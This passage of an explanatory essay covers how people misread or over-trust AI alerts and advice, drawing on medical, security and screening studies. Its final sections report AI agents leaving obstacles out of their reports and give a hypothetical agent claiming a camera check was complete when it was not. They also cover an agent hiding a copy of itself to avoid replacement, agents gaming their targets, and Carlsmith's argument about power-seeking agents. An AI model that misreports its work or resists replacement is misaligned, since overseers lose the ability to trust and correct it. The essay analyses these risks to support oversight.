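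The score can be badly wrong if the model learned from an unrealistic mixture of cases. Suppose half of its training pictures showed a gun and, in a similar mix of pictures, 87 per cent of those scored at 87 per cent show one. The odds of a gun at that score are then 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. Because guns and harmless objects were equally common in training, a gun is about 6.7 times as likely as a harmless object to get that score. At a school where one object in 10,000 is a gun, the odds before any alert are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by 6.7 gives odds of about 1 to 1,500, so about one in 1,500 alerts scored at 87 per cent would show a real gun. Developers can correct for this with data from the place where the system will operate, but a guard cannot tell from the score whether they have.

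Training an AI system on an unrealistic mixture of cases can also affect people's judgement. In von Felten and colleagues' online experiment, 46 participants received advice from an AI system as they diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging when to rely on it. The system's bias and their tendency to neglect base rates reinforced each other.

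Even a well-calibrated score can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that an answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed how participants saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was right.

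A high confidence score can do harm if it discourages people from checking the system's output. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) varied the confidence scores shown by an AI system for diagnosing breast cancer. Low scores made participants take longer and agree with the system less. High scores slightly increased their trust and slightly worsened their performance, probably because they relied on the system too much.

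One remedy is to replace the percentage with a count, such as "of the last 200 alerts like this, one showed a gun". Von Felten and colleagues note that researchers have proposed such *natural frequencies* to make base rates easier to grasp, though people still have to do some mental arithmetic. The count would come from the school's own experience and would correct the misreading of a guard who took "87 per cent" literally, but it might also confirm another guard's belief that alerts are not worth opening.

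Telling people how accurate a system has been does not ensure that they will use it well. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time. Everybody received the accuracy figure, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

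### Where should the alert threshold be?

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, so that the system reports only the cases it scores highest. But some real guns, half hidden or in poor light, also get low scores, so a higher threshold means the system misses more guns. The table uses invented figures for a million objects, 100 of which are guns. It is based on the assumption that the guard acts on more of the real alerts when a larger share of all alerts is real.

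| Threshold | Guns flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts the guard acts on | Guns that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 50% | about 50 |
| Medium | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 80% | 72 |
| High | 60 | 100 | 38% | 95% | 57 |

On its own, the system finds the most guns at the low threshold, where it misses only one. But this guard responds to 22 more guns at the medium threshold than at the low one. If the guard acted on 95 per cent of real alerts at every threshold, the low one would be best, but only for a school that could cope with 9,999 false alarms. To choose a threshold, the school has to know how its guard responds to alerts as well as how the camera performs.

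Raising the threshold may leave people with both many misses and many false alarms. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, the sepsis model missed 40 per cent of cases, and at least 74 per cent of the visits it flagged were still false alarms. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four health systems, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients.

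Deciding when to send an alert involves a similar trade-off. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that if a system warns drivers early about an approaching ambulance, the ambulance may turn off before reaching them. The warning then becomes a false alarm, and drivers are less likely to comply with the next one. A later warning would be right more often but leave them less time to move out of the way.

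## How much accuracy is lost between the model's answer and the person's decision?

The threshold table above uses a guess for how often a guard acts on a real alert. Researchers can measure this kind of response by giving people an AI's answers, some of them wrong, and comparing their decisions with the AI's. People often do worse than the AI because they reject some of its right answers and follow some of its wrong ones. In one 2026 experiment, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who received its advice were right 62 to 67 per cent of the time.

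### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, an AI system. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

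The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when they ruled out a disease with high confidence and reduced it when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

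To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

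Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then supplies evidence, based on something the radiologist had not considered, that should multiply those odds by 16. That would raise them to 16 to 4, or 80 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist ends up at about 38 per cent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people held on to their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate.

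The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because radiologists, besides discounting them, treated them as independent evidence, although they were based on the same X-ray the radiologists had seen. Discounting alone would still have left radiologists better off, because they would have moved their estimates in the right direction, though not far enough. Suppose a shadow makes a radiologist think a disease is 60 per cent likely, and the AI puts it at 30 per cent. If only 10 per cent of patients have the disease, a prediction of 30 per cent is, taken alone, evidence for it, and the radiologist may go above 60. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so the lower figure is a reason to come down. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

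These results are averages, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and the radiology paper has circulated since 2023. Today's models can read a patient's notes as well as the image, so the radiologist may have less to add.

### Two mistakes that an average hides

The radiologists' main failing was under-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) stresses that the opposite mistake, over-reliance, is a behavior rather than a feeling. For example, a tired guard may distrust the camera and still go along with it to save time.

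A single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two mistakes. In this invented example, two guards each judge 100 pictures with help from an AI that gets 80 of them right.

| | AI right, guard follows | AI right, guard rejects | AI wrong, guard follows | AI wrong, guard rejects | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting guard | 76 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Sceptical guard | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80 |

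Both guards are right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone. But if all the AI's mistakes are guns labelled harmless, the trusting guard misses 16 guns by following it, while the sceptical guard misses only four. A course that taught guards to trust the camera more would help the sceptical guard but would not address the trusting guard's main problem, which is following the AI when it is wrong.

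In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right three times in four. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent they would have achieved by always accepting it. In every 100 decisions, they rejected right advice about 24 times and followed wrong advice about 14 times.

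Participants were slightly better than chance at spotting bad advice. Across all the groups in the experiment, they rejected about two right answers for every wrong one. If they had rejected advice at random, they would have rejected three right answers for every wrong one.

Each participant judged 16 listings and, on average, rejected correct advice about three times and followed wrong advice about twice. Most participants must have made both mistakes, because their scores varied no more than chance would produce. If some had always followed the AI and the rest had always rejected it, the first group would have been right about 75 per cent of the time and the second about 25 per cent.

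The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than no advice. Participants also received a fixed fee however well they did, and a person spending their own money on a car might look more carefully.

### Security analysts told that an email was safe

Over-reliance was the more serious problem in a trial with security analysts, whose work includes checking emails that employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that labels such emails as malicious or not. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. Some worked without AI, while others saw the AI's verdict and a short justification. Bono told the second group that about 95 per cent of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

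The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono inserted false verdicts. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the AI appeared to have cleared for a plausible reason. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, while those working without AI missed such emails 17 per cent of the time.

The same analysts became better at recognising harmless emails. When the AI correctly called an email safe, they agreed 86 per cent of the time, while analysts without AI reached the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Each queue contained 19 of these emails and one disguised attack. At those rates, an analyst judged about 17 of the 20 correctly with AI and about 13 without it. The AI raised accuracy on this part of the work but made the one dangerous email much more likely to get through. Analysts with AI avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra attack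 they missed, a trade-off that may suit a newsletter company but be far too risky for a bank.

They also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 14 per cent of the AI's correct "safe" verdicts although they knew how reliable those verdicts were.

People who agree with a wrong answer are not always over-relying on the AI. When the AI labelled a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it. But 48 per cent of those working without AI also thought the email was an attack, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Without a comparison group, a researcher would have blamed the AI for mistakes that most of those who agreed would have made anyway.

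Microsoft sells the product and employs Bono, but this result is unflattering enough that bias in the product's favour seems unlikely. The planted errors are a bigger limitation. Attacks that fool a good AI are probably subtle, and analysts working alone might miss them too, so the real gap could be smaller. Over-reliance was also a central concern among the 25 security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

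An older experiment found the same error in radiologists, although radiologists in Agarwal's study gave AI too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it, as the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

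Radiologists evidently have no fixed tendency to trust or doubt AI. In the mammogram experiment they saw a definite rating after a run of correct ones, whereas Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and had to decide how far to adjust their own estimates. That difference may explain some of the contrast in how much they relied on the AI, although nobody has compared the two directly. A hospital that has measured over-reliance with one AI system should not assume that its staff will behave the same way with the next.

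### What gets lost on the way in and on the way out

Accuracy can be lost before a chatbot answers, if the person describes the problem badly. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six models judged the urgency of 60 medical cases. The models were right 81.8 per cent of the time when the case was written in a structured format, and 78.7 per cent when it was written in a patient's natural language and the model could answer freely. When the description was sparse, the models tended to underestimate the urgency.

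Three points is a small loss, but the test involved no real patients. It changed the description of the symptoms and the ways the model could reply. An anxious person at home may also forget to mention a symptom, or not know that it matters. Professionals face a similar problem. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but nobody could give it to CheXpert.

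People can misread a good answer, or accept a bad one because it is well written. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said they found the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

The format of the answer also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal. Some worked alone, and the others received answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

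A ranked list of possible diagnoses seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong first suggestion, even though doctors are used to such lists and a list ought to remind them that the first idea may be wrong. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether its explanation was sound. Those who received a single wrong diagnosis adopted it 25 to 31 per cent of the time. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

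Their experiment also shows why reliance on chatbots is hard to measure. They counted a radiologist who chose the first item as following the AI, but one who chose the fourth had arguably relied on it just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in a long conversation there may be no single moment when the person accepts the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can influence which questions a person asks, and the usual measures, such as how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's, will not detect that.

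### Do better models solve the problem?

A 2024 trial suggested that doctors gained almost nothing from using a strong language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases and received a score for their reasoning. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

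Some later results are much more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with a model got the right answer, and none of the others did. Both better models and the choice of participants may have contributed to the stronger result. Students facing an unfamiliar disease have little opinion of their own to defend, whereas the physicians in the earlier trial were already doing fairly well.

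A more accurate model will not help much if people keep rejecting its correct answers. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict followed 67.8 per cent of its right advice and rejected 43.8 per cent of its wrong advice. If those rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, the participants' own accuracy would be 0.95 × 67.8 + 0.05 × 43.8, or about 67 per cent. The AI's accuracy would have risen by 20 points and theirs by five, widening the gap between them from 13 points to 28.

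If an AI became more accurate, people would probably notice and follow it more often. That would reduce under-reliance, but it would also make them less likely to catch the remaining mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues predict that those mistakes will also become harder to detect, because a more capable system's wrong answers are more convincing. This prediction still needs testing.

### What have tests of remedies found?

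*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to decide before the AI's answer appears. Others try to help people understand the AI better, through explanations or statements of how certain it is.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and they often raise accuracy. Mishra and colleagues gave one group of participants a written reason for the AI's verdict on a car. Another group saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. A third group saw all three verdicts with a reason for each. The table gives percentages of all decisions for three of the four groups.

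| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| One verdict with a reason | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Three verdicts with reasons | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Participants' accuracy rose because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had arranged for it to be no more accurate when the two agreed. Agreeing more often helped because the AI was right three times in four. If it had been right less than about 47 per cent of the time, the same change would have made participants less accurate.

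Spitzer's team is more optimistic about explanations, concluding that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, but the study's figures only partly support the team's conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time, much less than those who saw a list of diagnoses but no less than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent against 75). When the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions of the AI were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than every group of radiologists.

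In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, when the model gave a biased answer, physicians' own answers often failed to improve or got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect is.

An explanation is more likely to help if the user can check it without relying on the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A school guard who receives the picture along with a gun alert can at least look for the gun, while a written explanation of the alert would mostly add another claim the guard has to take on trust.

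Displaying the AI's confidence has a similar weakness. In a summary of earlier work, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty. This helps only when the model is wrong. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every diagnosis, yet the uncertain predictions were the ones that did harm. People often misunderstand such numbers, as the experiments on confidence scores described earlier also found.

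Asking people to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer should reduce over-reliance, since they have to look at the evidence first. Mishra and colleagues note that earlier studies of this approach, known as cognitive forcing, found that it does reduce over-reliance but requires more effort. However, it could easily make under-reliance worse, because people who have written down an answer have something to defend. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. In the invented example, probably only the trusting guard should commit first.

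One part of Agarwal's experiment comes close to testing the effect of committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's. Thirty-five radiologists recorded a diagnosis for each of 50 patients before seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers found no evidence that the order of the information affected the quality of the diagnoses. However, they designed this part to check their other results, and a trial of committing first would need to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

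There is less evidence on training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are also trained to use AI. Agarwal's radiologists read about how CheXpert worked and how it compared with radiologists, studied its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16 per cent thought CheXpert was inaccurate, but the radiologists still gave its predictions about a quarter of the weight they deserved. Because they all received the same preparation, the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

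Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, but it made no significant difference to the results. This suggests that the radiologists were already trying and did not know how to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment.

Neither years of experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists gained from using it. Those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more, according to a 2026 analysis that the paper cites. Most training courses teach people about the AI's errors. It may be at least as useful to record each person's own errors, so that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI knows how often he or she has turned out to be right.

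## Would taking people out of the decision remove the risk?

If people misread correct outputs, an organisation could take them out of the decision. In the used-car experiment, participants would have done better by accepting every AI answer. At Target, the security software could have deleted the attackers' malware automatically if staff had allowed it. Even Kroll and colleagues, who want engineers to study whole systems, describe humans as "often the most hazardous components".

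### The case for letting the AI decide

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves on them only by correcting more than he or she spoils. Let a be the share of answers the AI gets right, c the share of those right answers that the person accepts, and r the share of wrong answers that the person puts right. The two together are right with probability:

a × c + (1 − a) × r

A reviewer improves on the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × (1 − c), meaning that the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they overrule right ones. Suppose an AI is right 83 times in 100 and a reviewer corrects half of its 17 mistakes. The reviewer then improves accuracy only if they overrule fewer than about one in ten of the right answers. If the AI is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit falls to one in 38. So the more accurate the AI is,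 the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

Many reviewers fail this test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The result depended heavily on which one was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The people identifying birds presumably knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

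These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since. If the pattern still holds, many tasks that used to resemble the bird task will now resemble the hotel review task. Combinations of people and AI did relatively well on one kind of task, creating content, but a guard judging an alert is choosing between answers.

Medicine supplies the most striking recent results. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a simulated case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as the answers come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

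| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

A doctor who solves about a third of the hard cases may not be well placed to decide when a system that solves five-sixths of them is wrong. (Checking a diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, so the doctor's own score does not settle the matter.)

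Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, which used the records of real emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard Medical School graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three points between triage, when staff first assess a patient's urgency, and admission. At triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of 76 cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. On separate questions about how to manage a patient's care, the model scored 89 per cent and physicians scored 34 per cent.

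### What the medical tests leave out

The *New England Journal of Medicine* picks cases that are difficult and instructive. None of the patients is healthy, so the cases cannot be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. EconoTimes also points out that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with specialist teams. A family doctor would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so 36 per cent is not the standard of care the patient would actually get.

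Neither study measured whether patients got better. A doctor's work includes getting frightened or forgetful people to describe what is wrong and deciding whether a test is worth the pain, the wait and the risk. The Harvard model received only text, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. If a nurse had missed a rash, it would not have been in the text.

Still, MAI-DxO leads doctors by 47 points on hard cases, so its performance would have to drop a great deal in a hospital before it fell behind them. These gaps are a reason to test it there, not to assume that doctors would do better. Microsoft plans to run such a test with Beth Israel. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The company has not given a start date.

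### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening has better evidence because researchers have run trials with real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

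*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44.2 per cent. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. A more informative measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

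*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's interval cancer results in January. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). That is about 82 women against 93, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had set out to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and they succeeded. Screening was also more sensitive with AI support, catching 80.5 per cent of cancers compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to epocrates, so screening was equally good at clearing healthy women.

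MASAI's rule may have worked partly because it did not depend on radiologists trusting the score. A mammogram with a score of 10 went to a second reader regardless of what the first reader thought of the AI. Radiologists still had to interpret the marks on the image, and because the trial introduced the scores and marks together, its results cannot show how much each contributed. The trial also did not test the AI alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

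Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to taking people out of the decision. One radiologist working with AI was no worse at detecting cancer than the usual two radiologists. The AI alone was also no worse, finding 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (margin of error 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists read the same mammograms, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone. But for this one well-defined task, the case for taking people out is quite strong.

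The same may not be true elsewhere, even within breast screening. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, adding AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8 per cent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study but advises against using it because each study addressed a different question. A much larger trial of AI-aided screening is now under way in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

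### Where human judgement goes

If the school's camera called the police directly, the guard would no longer have to notice and believe the alert. In the earlier invented calculation, the chance of a successful response to a real gun would rise from 68 per cent to 0.99 × 0.90, or 89 per cent. However, the police would also get every false alarm, which could mean about 100 for each real gun. The guard's decision would pass to an armed officer at the gate, who would have less time to judge whether the object was a gun or an umbrella.

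Taking people out of the decision can also move human judgement to an earlier stage. The Mars Polar Lander had no crew to misread its sensors, but its engineers had written their own misunderstanding into the software.

In breast screening, much of this earlier judgement goes into setting the AI's threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in England's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the AI caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, including some that appeared only in the following years, while the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the threshold needed resetting because the incoming cases differed from the earlier ones. A clinic with no radiologists in the decision would still need somebody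 to notice such a change and choose a new threshold.

Software updates raise the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI model on the same kind of Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both versions gave that score to roughly 45 per cent of interval cancers. A clinic that used MASAI's rule and installed the update would change which women got a second reader, even if nobody there reconsidered the rule.

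People also set the AI's goals. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic agent that someone has told to get through as many cases as possible, and that may put off difficult patients because they take longest. In another example, a factory's quality-control agent maximises its detection score by classifying every item as defective, and production stops. Each agent does what its target rewards, much as the cuttermen at the Durham colliery did.

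Even when an agent does a whole job by itself, somebody usually reads its report. In November 2026 OpenAI said that in two tests its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose a head teacher asks an agent to confirm that all 40 of the school's cameras are working, and the agent cannot connect to three of them. If it reports on the other 37 and adds that the check is complete, the head teacher can understand the report and still wrongly believe that all 40 have been checked. A clearer screen or better training, which are remedies for misread alerts, would not help much here because the report leaves out the three cameras. To notice the omission, the head teacher would have to know how many cameras the school has and count the ones in the report.

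La Malfa and colleagues tried to map how risks change when an agent replaces a worker instead of assisting one. They had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of things going wrong, based on 2,078 tasks from a US government database of jobs. When the agent did the task alone, the risks fell mainly on the organisation, as failed operations and lost money. When it assisted a worker, they fell mainly on the worker. The largest categories overall were mistakes by agents (30.6 per cent of scenarios) and the loss of workers' skills and ability to oversee (21.3 per cent). Both were more common where people and agents worked together.

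These percentages describe scenarios a language model generated, so they don't measure how often the risks occur. Forty-five workers rated a sample of the scenarios from their own jobs as plausible, averaging about four out of five, but plausible risks can still be rare. The study is more useful as a warning that keeping a person involved is not automatically the safe choice.

Moving judgement from the guard to the people who set the threshold is sometimes an improvement. A guard has a few seconds and a blurred picture, while several people can set a threshold over weeks, using data from thousands of cases. The organisation can also test the threshold before relying on it. But a badly chosen threshold affects every camera until somebody finds out, whereas a guard's mistake affects one alert. Automation therefore suits decisions where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. Sending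 armed police to a school is not such a decision, but deleting a suspicious program from Target's server probably would have been, since the company could have restored a harmless program afterwards.

The people who remain also get the cases that the AI cannot handle. These will often be the hardest, and if the AI does all the ordinary work, people will have less practice.

### Is the danger in the AI or in its setting?

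So far, the AI system has been something that performs its task well or badly. An autonomous agent, which plans and acts over many steps, might also cause harm because of what it is disposed to do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss a version of this argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, extra resources and continued operation are often useful for reaching it.
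2. An agent's goal may differ from what people want, for instance because its training rewarded the wrong thing.
3. A sufficiently capable agent with such a goal could therefore try to gain control of resources, or to stop people from interfering.

The risk can arise without the agent being conscious or hostile, and without an operator misreading anything. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument does not show that every capable AI will seek power or resist being switched off, because that depends on the system and its constraints.

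Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk that treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract people from how the parts of real systems interact. They also think that many people who worry about AI safety wrongly assume AI is too new for traditional safety methods, and so turn to technical fixes such as aligning a model or adding filters. In their view, these fixes often improve how the model functions without making anyone safer, and leave front-line developers and users responsible for the rest.

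Part of the dispute disappears once different sources of harm are kept apart. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. These fit a simpler division into AI-driven, AI-enabled and socio-technical risk:

| Risk | How the harm starts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven | The agent pursues something its users do not want | An agent hides a copy of itself so that its owner cannot replace it |
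| AI-enabled | A person uses AI to do harm | A fraudster has a model write convincing emails |
| Socio-technical | Organisations deploy AI carelessly or under pressure | A company skips a safety test because a rival is about to launch |

The two sides largely agree about the fraudster and the hurried company. Both would look at who has access to the AI, what the company's incentives are and who could have stopped the launch. They disagree about the word "socio-technical". The table applies it to only one kind of risk, while Kroll and colleagues would apply it to all three, since every agent runs on computers that someone owns and under rules that someone set.

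The two views really conflict over the agent that hides a copy of itself. Someone persuaded by Carlsmith's argument would say the fault is in the agent and will turn up wherever people use it, so developers need to find it before anyone deploys the agent. Kroll and colleagues would ask why the agent could copy itself, who gave it that access and why nobody was watching.

Both questions are worth asking, and the answers do not exclude each other. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves say that an AI's effects depend on what it is permitted to do, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. They describe the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

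G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, so we cannot use the formula to calculate a danger level, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed. But the formula gives equal weight to the abilities of institutions and those of the AI, which is close to what Kroll and colleagues want.

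In principle, researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the model while keeping the setting the same, then changing the setting while keeping the model the same. OpenAI's finding about unreported obstacles comes fairly close to this on a small scale. The omissions became more common when the model changed and much less common when OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so they depended on both the model and what surrounded it. Identifying both this cause and this remedy required looking at both.

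However, a missing line in a report is far less serious than a catastrophe, and a very capable agent could make this kind of experiment hard to interpret. The method assumes that the setting stays as the researchers arranged it, but an agent could change the setting if it could persuade its supervisor to give it more access or get around the restrictions on its own. Safety engineers can treat such an agent as an intruder already inside the building and limit what it can reach. Whether those limits would hold depends on how capable the agent is, which is a good reason to study the agent as well as its surroundings. Kroll and colleagues are right that a model's dispositions do not determine the outcome by themselves, but researchers still need to ask what those dispositions are.

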